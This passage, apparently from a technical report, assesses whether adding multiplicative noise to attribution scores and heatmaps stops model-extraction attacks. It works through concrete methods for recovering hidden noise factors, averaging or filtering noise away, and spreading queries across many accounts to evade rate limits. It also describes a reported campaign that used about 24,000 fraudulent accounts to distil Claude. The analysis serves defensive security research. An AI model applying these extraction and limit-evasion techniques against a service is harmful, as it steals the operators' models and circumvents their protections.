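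Grana studies a similar hidden factor, but puts it in the inputs. In his example, a mortgage company asks a service how likely a customer is to default. Before running the model, the service changes an input x to x + γ(x + λε), where γ and λ are secret constants and ε is a fresh standard normal draw. An attacker who fits a line to the answers gets (1 + γ) times the true weight, even with unlimited queries. If the weight is 2 and γ is 0.1, the estimate converges to 2.2.

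However, an attacker who knows λ can work out the bias from the scatter of the answers around the line. Here the scatter has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing this by λ gives a bias of 0.2, and subtracting that from 2.2 recovers the weight of 2. Grana therefore suggests that the service would probably randomise both constants. The method also makes the predictions themselves wrong for honest users.

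Noise on the bank's attribution scores leaves the predictions correct, and that allows a different attack. By completeness, the exact scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average applicant's. Each exact score is the released score divided by its hidden factor, so every answer gives an equation

R′₁/F₁ + R′₂/F₂ + R′₃/F₃ = f(x) − f(x′)

The unknowns are 1/F₁, 1/F₂ and 1/F₃, and the equation is linear in them. Years at address drops out because its score is zero. If the attacker knows the average applicant's output, three suitable applications are enough:

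| Distances for income, savings and job | Released scores | Output above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.2, 2.7, 0.8 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3.3, 2.7, 0.8 | 9 |
| 2, 4, 2 | 2.2, 5.4, 0.8 | 9 |

Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 1.1/F₁ = 2, so the income factor is 0.55. Subtracting the first row from the third leaves 2.7/F₂ = 2, so the savings factor is 1.35. Substituting both factors into the first row leaves 0.8/F₃ = 1, so the factor for years in job is 0.8. If the attacker doesn't know the average applicant's output, it becomes a fourth unknown, and the attacker needs a fourth query.

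The attack is unnecessary against the linear credit model, since the outputs in the table already show that one more unit of income adds 2 points. It is more useful against a nonlinear model with many features. An attacker who has solved for the factors can remove the noise from every later explanation, including those the bank wrote for other people. The attacker needs exact outputs on the same scale as the scores. If the scores explain the log-odds of default, for example, and the bank publishes a probability p, the attacker first has to calculate ln(p/(1 − p)).

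### Using a known total to remove noise

Knowing the exact total also helps the attacker against fresh noise. In the example at σ = 0.5, the bank releases scores of 2.2, 2.7 and 0.8, which add up to 5.7. If the attacker knows the exact scores add up to 7, 1.3 points are missing. Most of the shortfall probably comes from income, because larger scores have larger errors.

If the noise factors are Gaussian, the error in score Rᵢ has variance σ²Rᵢ². The best correction gives each feature a share Rᵢ²/ΣRⱼ² of the missing points, which reduces the variance of its score by that feature's share. For the score of 4, the share is 16/21, or 76%.

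| | Income | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the missing points | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Typical error before | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Typical error after | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Released score in the example | 2.20 | 2.70 | 0.80 |
| Corrected score in the example | 3.19 | 2.95 | 0.86 |

The typical error for income falls by about half, while the other two barely change. A single correction can also make a score worse. In this example, the savings score was already too high, and the correction raises it further.

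The attacker also needs the exact scores to calculate the correct shares. Using the released scores instead would assign 57% of the missing points to savings and only 38% to income, giving 2.69 for income and 3.44 for savings. A sensible attacker would calculate the shares from averages of some repeats. With accurate shares, learning the income weight to within 5% takes about 24 answers instead of 100, but savings still takes 81 and years in job 96.

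The correction becomes weaker as the explanation spreads over more features. With 20 equally important features, it reduces the variance of each score by only 5%. It is probably most useful to someone who has obtained the bank's letters to other customers but can't query the model, because an attacker who can query exact outputs doesn't need the scores.

### Skipping the explanation

The noise affects only the attribution scores, so an attacker who sees exact outputs can still recover the credit model with five queries by raising one feature at a time.

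Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this is practical on commercial services. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 parameters, and the attacker can usually solve for them with d + 1 random queries if the service reports precise probabilities. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML services they examined all did so at the time. They set up their own models as targets and copied two logistic regressions on Amazon, one with 650 queries and the other with 1,485. Each copy agreed with its target on every tested input.

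They also copied a decision tree that BigML had trained on German credit data. Solving equations doesn't work for a tree, so they used the reported confidence values to tell its branches apart and varied the inputs to find where each branch began. The attack took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes.

Rounding the probabilities doesn't help much. Suppose the credit model gives the average applicant a 50% probability of repaying, and an applicant with one more unit of income about 88.1%. If the bank rounds this to 88%, the attacker calculates ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, which is close to the weight of 2. Yan and colleagues likewise found that rounding to two decimals gave weak protection against their attack.

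For a nonlinear model, the attacker can use the outputs to compute noise-free explanations. If the attacker represents an unknown feature by its average value, computing exact Shapley scores for four features takes 2⁴ = 16 queries per applicant, one for each combination of known and unknown features. Twenty features would take over a million, so the attacker would have to sample the combinations.

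Magara and colleagues' attack without explanations uses predictions differently. It starts from a few ordinary examples and mixes their feature values to create new inputs. It then searches between pairs of inputs that the model classifies differently to find the decision boundary. Finally, it alters randomly chosen features to generate the rest of the surrogate's training data. On models with continuous features, the surrogate's fidelity was 16.3 percentage points higher than with Autolycus when the service withheld the bin edges in its LIME explanations.

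To stop all of these attacks, the bank would have to hide or distort its outputs as well as its explanations, and distorting the outputs could change who gets a loan.

### When the noise makes copying expensive

The noise is more useful if the bank publishes only "approved" or "declined". The attacker then has no exact total for correcting the scores or solving for hidden factors, and can't calculate exact differences between outputs. The attacker can only average the noisy scores or search for the decision border.

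*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) cites an algorithm that learns the decision boundary of a linear classifier with d features from labels alone. In experiments, it needed about 2d·ln(1/e) queries to reduce the overall error in the weights to e, assuming the logarithm in the paper's formula is natural. The table compares this with the other ways to reach a 5% error in a linear model, assuming fresh noise at σ = 0.5.

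| Features | Exact explanations | Exact outputs | Noisy explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 24 |
| 20 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 100 | 599 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 100 | 5,991 |

In one sense, the noise achieves what the bank wanted for the four-feature credit model, because the explanations no longer help an attacker, who can learn the weights faster from the decisions. But those 24 decisions still reveal the weights up to a common factor. At 17 features, the two methods need about the same number of queries. For larger models, noisy explanations reveal more than decisions, although they are still a hundred times less efficient than exact explanations. An attacker who wants 1% accuracy needs 2,500 noisy explanations, and using decisions then takes fewer queries for models with up to about 270 features.

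More features also make it harder for the attacker to avoid the noise. With 1,000 features, the attacker needs 1,001 exact outputs to learn a linear model, and at least 1,000 equations to solve for a fixed factor on every feature. Yan and colleagues say their own attack requires a lot of resources in fields such as computer vision, where models can have hundreds of thousands of input dimensions.

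Nonlinear models take more queries to copy because the attacker has to learn about many different inputs. If the bank allows 1,000 queries, an attacker who repeats each input 25 times can study only 40 inputs. Repetition cuts the noise on each score to a fifth, but it leaves the surrogate far fewer examples to learn from. The attacker doesn't face this trade-off with a linear model, because every new input gives more information about the same weights.

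Some evidence suggests that repeating queries can fail in practice. ADAGE's defence still prevented an attacker from copying a graph model when the attacker repeated each query up to 200 times. Averaging 200 independent errors reduces them about 14-fold, which may not be enough if the noise is large. The noise in that test affected labels or the model's internal representation of the data, so the result doesn't show how well an attack on noisy credit scores would work.

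The bank could also add noise to its decisions. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested attacks on a service that returned only labels and randomly flipped 10% of them. The paper's own attack remained the most successful of those it compared. If the service decides independently on each query whether to flip the label, an attacker who repeats a query five times and takes the majority answer gets the wrong label less than 1% of the time. The noise would also give the wrong decision to about one in ten honest applicants who ask only once, which the bank would struggle to justify.

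### Query limits and pooled accounts

Averaging requires many explanations, so the obvious response is to limit how many each customer can get. With σ = 0.5 and ten explanations per account, one customer can learn the weights only to within 16%. But ten customers who pool their explanations can learn them to within 5%, and 250 can learn them to within 1%.

Identical repeats are easy to notice, but attackers can use different applications instead, which works just as well against a linear model. The bank therefore has to judge whether a series of plausible applications is an attack. Yan and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on a spam filter with 46 features, with the alarm set to go off when the tool estimated that the attacker had extracted 60% of the model. An earlier tool raised the alarm only after 36 repeats of each query, or about 1,700 queries in total, when the copy agreed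 with the filter on 90% of test inputs. Their own tool raised it after 17 repeats, when agreement was 70%.

They also used the estimate to control the noise, adding little at first and much more as the queries revealed more about the model. This kept the copy's accuracy at 50–60% even under heavy querying, but the service's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on how strict the settings were. Yan and colleagues say that their defence slows the attack but does not rule it out, and they leave the problem of users working together to the design of the service. Oksuz and colleagues add that some attacks need so few queries that they can look like normal use, and that an attacker can divide the queries among several identities.

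Language models offer a recent large-scale example of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages around 670 per account, so no single account needed to make an extraordinary number of requests. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The developers wanted text to train their own models on, not attribution scores, and a bank that checks identity documents would be harder to flood with accounts. That protection might not hold if the bank lets brokers or comparison websites send applications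 for many people.

The bank could give each customer a permanent set of random factors. More queries from the same account would then not reduce the attacker's error, and at σ = 0.5 the attacker would need 100 accounts instead of ten to bring it down to 5%. This works only if the bank hides its exact outputs. Otherwise the attacker can solve for each account's factors with three or four queries.

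A company that can't prevent copying might still try to prove it. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a neural network's internal representations, then measures how much information a suspected copy's representations share with them. If the amount is above a threshold, the suspect is treated as a copy. A linear credit model has no internal representations to compare, and two banks might arrive at similar weights independently.

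Better detection of pooled accounts can greatly reduce the number of answers that attackers collect. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99%. A similar cut would protect noisy credit scores less than it seems, because the attacker's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. An attacker who would have learned the weights to within 1% would still learn them to within about 3% after losing 90% of the answers, and to within 10% after losing 99%.

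## Noise on LIME and SHAP explanations in the AUTOLYCUS experiments

Averaging many noisy scores recovers their sizes, but some attackers, including those who use Autolycus, don't need the sizes. *AUTOLYCUS*, the paper that introduced this attack, also tests noise as a defence. It measures the effects of noise in the training data and of both fresh and fixed noise on LIME's boundaries. It makes an argument about noise on SHAP scores but doesn't measure the effect. None of this noise multiplies scores by random factors, so the results apply to the bank's scheme only indirectly.

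### How the attack chooses its queries

The attacker starts with genuine records from every class, typically one per class when the service uses LIME and five when it uses SHAP. The service returns a label and an explanation for each record. The attacker ranks the features by the absolute value of their scores and makes two new records for each of the top three, one with that feature lowered and one with it raised, leaving the other features unchanged.

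SHAP gives only scores, so the attacker changes the feature by a step based on the scale of their own data. LIME also gives the edges of the bin that contains the current value, so the attacker places the new values just outside them. The attacker adds the new records to a queue and repeats the procedure until the queries run out. They then train a surrogate of the same type as the target on all the collected records and labels.

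For the applicant with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the attacker would create six new applications by altering income, savings and years in job. If the bank declines the original and approves the version with more income, the decision boundary lies between them. The attacker does not use the 4 in any calculation. Oksuz and colleagues, the three researchers who devised the attack, now describe it as closer to active learning, in which a learner picks its own examples, than to attacks that extract parameters from gradients.

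### How well it copies

The original experiments covered six datasets and simple models such as logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and decision trees. The best-known result is for a logistic regression that classifies breast tumours. *AUTOLYCUS* reports that a surrogate built using SHAP explanations and five starting records per class reached 99.2% fidelity after 100 queries. About 85 of the dataset's 569 records were used for evaluation, so the surrogate disagreed with the original model on less than one record per test on average.

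A hundred queries is not especially few for this model, which has 30 features and therefore 31 parameters. An attacker with exact outputs could usually find those parameters in 31 queries, but AUTOLYCUS works from labels and explanations instead. Oksuz and colleagues say they can't give a direct ratio between the two methods' query counts on this dataset because the earlier work on solving equations doesn't report a count for it.

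The published fidelities also somewhat overstate the attack's success. Magara and colleagues point out that the original experiments trained several surrogates in each setting and reported only the one most similar to the target, using the same records to select it and to measure its final fidelity. The journal lists the code and data behind *AUTOLYCUS* as reproduced, but reproducing the results doesn't remove this bias.

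Magara and colleagues reran the attack, retraining each target on ten different splits of the data and averaging over all the surrogates. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each part of an explanation added to the fidelity of a copied logistic regression. One column compares SHAP's ranking with a random choice of features, and the other compares LIME's bin edges with steps of one unit from the current value.

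| Dataset | Features (continuous) | Classes | Query limit | Gain from SHAP ranking | Gain from LIME edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 (30) | 2 | 100 | +1.2 | −10.2 |
| Crop | 7 (7) | 17 | 1,000 | −5.5 | +40.9 |
| Pen-written digits | 16 (16) | 10 | 1,000 | −1.9 | +18.6 |
| Adult income | 11 (3) | 2 | 1,000 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Nursery | 8 (0) | 3 | 1,000 | −10.2 | −0.8 |
| Mushroom | 21 (0) | 2 | 1,000 | −11.2 | −8.7 |

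On the breast-cancer model, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by about one point, so even a defence that completely destroyed the ranking would hardly have changed the result.

### Noise in the training data

The bank could add noise to its customers' records before it trains the model. This noise usually comes from differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. The standard version draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal curve. The scale of the noise is the largest change one record could make to the released result, divided by a number called the privacy parameter, so a smaller parameter means more noise.

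Training on noisy data changes the model that the bank runs, but the bank still returns that model's exact answers. A surrogate that reproduces the effects of the noise therefore counts as a better copy. The noise can make copying harder if it makes the model more complicated, such as by adding meaningless branches to a decision tree. It can't do this to a logistic regression, which has the same number of weights whatever data the bank trains it on. Every customer also gets decisions from a less accurate model.

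Differential privacy is also a poor fit for the bank's purpose. It hides what is particular to one person but preserves patterns common to many, such as the weight on income.

### Noise on LIME's boundaries

*AUTOLYCUS* tests two forms of noise on LIME's boundaries, one redrawn for every query and one fixed. It concludes that noise strong enough to matter damages the explanation more than it weakens the attack.

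In the credit model, for example, if incomes are normally distributed, LIME's default bins have edges at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 standard deviations from the average. An applicant whose income is 0.3 standard deviations above the average would read that an income between 0 and 0.67 helped by a certain amount. If the bank adds independent Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both edges, the stated range will exclude the applicant's own income in about one explanation out of five, and the applicant can see that the explanation is wrong. The attacker can usually still use an edge that is off by 0.3, because they only need a value to try next.

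The edges remain useful when moved slightly because they are only quartiles of the service's background data, not decision boundaries. Their main use is to spread queries across a feature's range, whereas a step of one unit may hardly change a feature with a wide range.

Magara and colleagues effectively tested fixed noise on the edges, although they designed the experiment for another purpose. The attacker estimated the edges, which are quartiles, from the starting records alone, so the errors in them stayed the same throughout the attack. For the crop data, the attacker had 17 records, one per class. If the features were normally distributed, a typical edge would be off by about a third of a standard deviation. The logistic regression still gained 40.7 points with the estimated edges, compared with 40.9 with the service's own. On the pen-written digits, with only ten records, the gain fell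 from 18.6 points to 12.9. Errors of this size can therefore reduce the attacker's gain, but they leave most of it in place.

Fresh noise is easier for an attacker to handle because the same three edges appear in many explanations. If a feature is among the top three in half of 1,000 answers, and half of those answers report its middle edge, the attacker has 250 noisy versions of one number. Averaging them reduces an error of 0.3 to 0.02. Autolycus doesn't need to average the edges, since fresh errors only scatter its queries around each edge. That scatter may even help, because the attack tends to send too many similar queries.

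The privacy parameter can give a false impression of how strong such noise is. Suppose one customer's record can shift an income edge by at most 0.01. At a privacy parameter of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.014. Raising the standard deviation to 0.3 requires lowering the parameter to about 0.05. If the bank adds fresh noise to each answer, the privacy guarantee also weakens with every answer. In the simplest calculation the parameters add up, so 100 answers with a parameter of 1 each give a total of 100, which guarantees practically no privacy. Fixed noise avoids this because the bank adds noise to each edge once and reuses the same noisy value.

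When Magara and colleagues gave Autolycus randomly chosen features and edges calculated from the attacker's own sample, its average fidelity rose by 0.46 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The service's edges helped more when the attacker had records from only some of the classes. When those records covered 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, fidelity was 5.4 points higher with the service's edges than with the attacker's own. Noise on the edges could remove some of that advantage, but such an attacker would still do much better with their own edges than with none.

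Noise has worked better against attackers who use counterfactual explanations, which show an applicant a similar application that would have received a different decision. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) found that noise from differential privacy hindered this kind of extraction but also made the model and the counterfactuals worse. The difference makes sense because a counterfactual shows the attacker where the model changes its decision. If noise moves the counterfactual, the attacker loses information that a sample of customer data can't replace.

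### Noise on SHAP scores

*AUTOLYCUS* argues that adding noise to SHAP explanations would do little to stop the attack, because the attack needs only a rough ranking of the features, and errors in the ranking average out over many queries. Noise mostly swaps features with similar scores, and altering the fourth most important feature instead of the third may be nearly as informative. If fresh noise pushes an important feature out of the top three in one explanation, that feature will probably return in the next.

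The argument that the noise evens out is weaker for the 100-query result. Ten of those queries are starting records, and each explanation the attacker acts on produces up to six more, so about 15 explanations determine the other 90 queries. That gives the attacker 45 chances to choose among the model's 30 features, and a few bad rankings could leave some features unexplored.

But the attack may not need even a rough order. Magara and colleagues tested choosing features at random, which is equivalent to adding noise so strong that nothing remains of the ranking. Across their 30 combinations of dataset and model, choosing by the scores gave the attack no average advantage over random choice that noise could remove. The average change in fidelity was −0.16 points with SHAP scores (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) and −0.64 points with LIME scores.

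Results for individual models varied widely around the average. For a decision tree trained on the mushroom data, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points, so heavy noise might have protected that model a little. For a logistic regression on the same data, the ranking lowered fidelity by 11.2 points, so noise would probably have helped the attacker. Over the six logistic regressions in the table, the ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 4.6 points. This may be because a linear model tends to give the same few features the largest scores for every input. An attacker who follows the ranking keeps changing those features and learns little about the rest, whereas one who chooses at random eventually changes them all. Magara and colleagues don't propose a rule for which models benefit, and they note that their test leaves out other uses of the scores, such as deciding how much to change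 a feature.

### What carries over to multiplicative noise

Multiplicative noise would probably hinder this attack even less than additive noise. In the credit example, the score for years at address stays at zero, so the attacker alters income, savings and years in job at any noise level. Reversing a score's sign doesn't change this, because the attacker ranks features by absolute score. If the bank instead adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, years at address enters the top three in about 42% of answers, and the attacker wastes two queries each time. In models with more features, multiplicative noise would change some of the attacker's choices, most often between features with similar scores.

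The bank's scheme has another gap with LIME, because it multiplies the scores by random noise but leaves the bin edges exact. The bank could remove the edges from the explanation or multiply them by noise too. At σ = 0.3, the noise would typically move an income edge of 40,000 by 12,000, which would confuse applicants without stopping an attacker who calculates the edges independently.

The effect of noise that stays fixed for each feature is harder to judge, because the random-choice experiment doesn't cover it. Random choice eventually selects every feature, but a permanently low noise factor could keep a useful feature out of the top three in nearly every answer. That feature would then vary only among the starting records, and the surrogate might get its weight badly wrong. An attacker who suspected this could choose some features at random.

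The failure of noise against AUTOLYCUS is also little evidence of how well noise works against attackers who use the size of each score, but the bank can't choose which attack it faces.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small tabular models. Oksuz and colleagues acknowledge that complex trees require larger and more varied starting data, and warn that a surrogate can agree with a tree on ordinary test records but still miss branches that those records never reach. On images, the attack failed even without noise because LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels gave the attacker too little information. One pixel rarely decides an image's label, so altering pixels one at a time uses many queries and seldom changes the label.

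## Noise on the heatmaps of image classifiers

AUTOLYCUS fails on images because its attacker alters one pixel at a time. Attackers who use all the pixel scores together do better. A service usually shows these scores as a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its score. Neighbouring pixels often have similar scores, so an attacker can clean multiplicative noise from a heatmap with a single query, by averaging over neighbours instead of over repeated answers.

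### Cleaning one map

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and every pixel in one patch of the cat's ear has a score of 4. The service multiplies each pixel's score by a separate random factor. At σ = 0.5, a typical released score is off by 2. If the attacker averages the scores of k pixels from the patch, the error falls by a factor of √k, as it does when averaging k repeated answers.

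| Square averaged | Pixels | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| 9 × 9 | 81 | 3% | 6% | 11% |

Fixing the noise factors for each image or each pixel position doesn't help here, because two neighbouring pixels in the same heatmap still have different factors and their errors partly cancel. Query limits don't help either, since the attacker needs only one heatmap.

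How well this works depends on the explanation method. Grad-CAM scores whole regions using one of the network's late layers, so its maps are coarse. A map might have 7 × 7 cells, which the service enlarges to fit a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Each cell then covers 1,024 pixels with nearly the same score. If the service applies the noise after enlarging the map, averaging over a cell reduces a 50% error to about 1.6%. If it applies the noise before enlarging, each cell has a single noise factor, and the attacker has only 49 noisy scores.

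Noise is much harder to remove from raw gradients, which change sharply from one pixel to the next and often change sign. If two neighbouring pixels have scores of 4 and −3, their average of 0.5 is far from both.

### Filters from radar imaging

Radar engineers have removed multiplicative noise from single images for decades. A patch of ground contains many small reflectors, whose echoes strengthen or cancel each other depending on their exact distances from the antenna. This produces speckle, a grainy pattern in which the true brightness is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1. The factor's standard deviation is 1 in a basic radar intensity image and falls to 0.5 when four independent images of the same scene are averaged. The noise levels in the credit example are therefore ordinary for radar.

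One standard way to reduce multiplicative noise in an image is to take the logarithm of each pixel, smooth the result and reverse the logarithm, much as an attacker can do with the credit scores. On a heatmap, this works badly where positive and negative scores meet, because the attacker has to smooth the absolute values and restore the signs afterwards. Scores close to zero also have large negative logarithms, which distort the average around them.

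The Lee filter, which Jong-Sen Lee introduced in 1980, doesn't need logarithms. For each pixel, it calculates the mean m and the variance v of the released scores in a surrounding window. A common version then estimates the true score as

m + W(R′ − m), with W = 1 − σ²m²/v

Here σ²m² is the variance that the noise alone would cause if every pixel in the window had the same true score. If v is no larger than this, the filter sets W to 0 and returns the plain average. If v is much larger, the window probably contains a real edge. W is then close to 1, and the filter leaves the pixel almost unchanged.

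Suppose half of a large window has true scores of 4 and the other half has true scores of 1. At σ = 0.5, m is 2.5 and v is about 4.4, so W is about 0.64. The table gives the typical error for a pixel on each side of the edge, ignoring the small errors in m and v.

| | True score 4 | True score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy map as released | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Plain average of the window | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Lee filter | 1.39 | 0.62 |

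The Lee filter does better than plain averaging on both sides, but it makes the lower scores slightly worse than they were in the noisy map. Plain averaging also wipes out small details. Averaging over a 5 × 5 square reduces a single pixel with a score of 10 among zeros to 0.4. The Lee filter would keep that pixel close to its released value, but that value includes the noise.

It is not clear that anyone has tried speckle filters on attribution maps that have deliberate noise added. Oksuz and colleagues list no attack of this kind among the 25 they review. The errors above come from calculations, and real maps contain fewer uniform patches than the example. Blurring should matter little to an attacker who only wants to know which regions the model uses, but it is more of a problem for one who needs the gradient at every pixel.

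### Copying a classifier without any images

Most attackers who copy an image classifier need pictures to send to it, and in a data-free attack they generate these pictures. *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, trains two networks against each other, a generator and a surrogate, which is the attacker's copy of the target. The generator turns random numbers into images, which the attacker sends to the target. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and trains the surrogate to match the target on those images.

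To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement L changes when each pixel changes. If f is the target and f̂ is the surrogate, then

∇L = (∂L/∂f̂)·∇f̂ + (∂L/∂f)·∇f

The attacker owns the surrogate and sees the target's outputs, so the attacker lacks only ∇f, the target's gradient with respect to the pixels. The WPI attack, known as DFME, estimates this gradient by shifting an image slightly and measuring how the disagreement between the two models changes. This takes extra queries, and the estimate is rough.

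*MEGEX* (2021) takes the target model's gradient, ∇f, directly from the explanation. If the service releases exact gradients, the attacker can train the generator as well as someone who had the target's parameters. In the later version of the work that Oksuz and colleagues review, the surrogate reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries. DFME, which used no explanations, needed 20 million queries to reach that accuracy. After 20 million queries with explanations, the surrogate's accuracy was 91.61%.

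Even the smaller number of queries, 2.5 million, would take about a month at one query per second. The attack also assumes that the service releases detailed explanations. *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022), a follow-up with the same title, defines the explanation as the gradient of every class's output. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and ten possible classes, so each explanation contains 30,720 numbers. A service that explained only the predicted class would release a tenth as many.

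None of these experiments multiplied the gradients by random factors, but the effect can be roughly estimated. With thousands of pixels, the noise is about σ times as long as the gradient and almost at right angles to it. The released gradient therefore points about 17° away from the true one at σ = 0.3, 27° at σ = 0.5 and 45° at σ = 1. An attacker who instead estimates the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image by shifting the image in one random direction is typically about 89° off, and would need about 1,500 such shifts, all at right angles to each other, to get within 45°. So a heatmap with σ = 1 could still save the attacker a lot of queries.

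The noise disrupts the generator's training more as the surrogate improves. The generator learns from the difference between the two models' gradients, which shrinks during training, while the noise stays proportional to the target's gradient. If the difference has fallen to 20% of the target's gradient, then at σ = 0.5 the noise is 2.5 times as large as the difference, and the generator's training direction is about 68° off. That direction is still as accurate as one estimated by shifting the image in about 420 directions.

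In MEGEX, the attacker uses the explanations only to train the generator. Noise on the heatmaps can make the attacker choose less useful images, but it doesn't change the target's predictions, which the surrogate learns from. If the heatmaps become too noisy to be useful, the attacker can ignore them and go back to DFME.

### When the service processes its gradients

Miura and colleagues also tested gradients that a service had processed to make them easier to read. On CIFAR-10, attacks using some of these gradients produced a less accurate surrogate than an attack using none. After 20 million queries, the surrogate reached about 60% accuracy when the service used SmoothGrad with 25 altered copies of each image, and about 40% with one or ten copies. DFME reached about 80% without explanations.

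The SmoothGrad result is the best evidence here that inaccurate heatmaps can disrupt an attack, but it doesn't carry over directly to multiplicative noise. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image, not to the gradient, so with one noisy copy the attacker receives the exact gradient for a slightly different image. In a deep network, this gradient can point in a very different direction from the one the attacker needs. With multiplicative noise, the scores are correct on average for the image the attacker sent.

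The results also depended on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients after 5 million queries. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, attackers hardly needed gradients. All the attacks did about equally well after 1 million queries, including one that sent random images from an untrained generator. Miura and colleagues conclude that attackers need more accurate gradients when the classification task is harder.

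Integrated gradients pose a different problem because each score is an average along a path. Miura and colleagues tried to recover the gradient at the end of the path by brightening the image very slightly, requesting a second explanation and subtracting one from the other. This method doubles the number of queries for each gradient. It gave about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did poorly on Fashion-MNIST. In their earlier work, it had succeeded on networks of up to four layers, and they suspect that deep networks are linear only over regions too small for it. However, Oksuz and colleagues report that the later version found integrated gradients useful on Fashion-MNIST.

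The attack may have failed for simpler reasons. It brightened each image by one part in 100 million, too little to register in the single-precision arithmetic that such networks normally use. Unless the experiment used higher precision, the two images were identical, and comparing their explanations could provide no information. The published formula also omits a division by the pixel's value, so for a linear model it returns the attribution score instead of the weight. The result is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients protect a model.

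Multiplicative noise would seriously hinder this method, because subtracting two similar scores removes most of the signal and leaves the noise. In the credit model, raising an applicant's income from 2 to 2.02 units above average raises the exact score from 4 to 4.04. With fresh noise at σ = 0.3, the difference between the released scores has a typical error of 1.7, more than 40 times the true difference of 0.04. Measuring that difference to within 10% would take about 180,000 answers for each of the two applications. A factor that stays fixed for each feature protects much less, because it only scales the difference by that factor.

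### Training the surrogate on heatmaps

Some attackers also train the surrogate on the target's heatmaps. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (2023), by Anli Yan and colleagues, describes an attack called DMEAE that combines a generator with a training penalty based on explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues' summary, DMEAE uses either Grad-CAM or LIME and produces more accurate surrogates than DFME on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

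Anli Yan and colleagues also tested DMEAE against altered explanations. The surrogate's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. However, the alteration was modelled on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a way of fooling image classifiers, and was not multiplicative noise. FGSM usually changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, with the direction calculated from a gradient. Applied to a heatmap, this would be closer to additive noise.

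The test's value as evidence about explanations in general depends on how much they help an attack without the defence. In an earlier attack by Anli Yan's group, which trained the surrogate on both predictions and explanations, the explanations improved accuracy by at most 1.25 points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST. The largest gains were 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. A defence that removed all the benefit of the explanations would barely change the MNIST results.

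Multiplicative noise has a further weakness if the attacker trains the surrogate to match each score by minimising the squared error. Suppose the surrogate gives a pixel a score of a, the exact score is R and the released score is R′. The average squared error is

(a − R)² + σ²R²

The noise adds only the second term, which doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the best value for a is still R. With enough images, training therefore averages out the noise without repeated queries or a filter, though it may need more images than it would without noise. This argument doesn't hold if each pixel position has a permanent factor, because the surrogate would then consistently learn the wrong scores. These would conflict with the target's exact predictions, and a careful attacker could notice the conflict.

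### Heatmaps that attackers make themselves

Withholding heatmaps would avoid these leaks, but attackers can produce their own, as in some versions of XaMEA, an attack also by Anli Yan's group that combines predictions with heatmaps. According to Oksuz and colleagues, explanations helped XaMEA most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attackers who produced their own explanations kept part of the advantage.

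Producing a heatmap can take many queries. An attacker who estimates the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image by changing one pixel value at a time needs 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each changed value. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels requires 150,529. Zhao (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, criticises pixel-by-pixel estimation for needing so many queries and being vulnerable to defences, and notes that the estimates vary a lot.

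The alternative in that paper uses superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. If the attacker divides the photograph into 100 superpixels and changes each as a unit, one rough heatmap takes 101 queries. This method works because neighbouring pixels are similar, which also makes noisy maps easy to clean. The attacker can also compute heatmaps from a partly trained surrogate, which needs no further queries but gives poor explanations until the surrogate resembles the target.

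### Noise that protects the photograph

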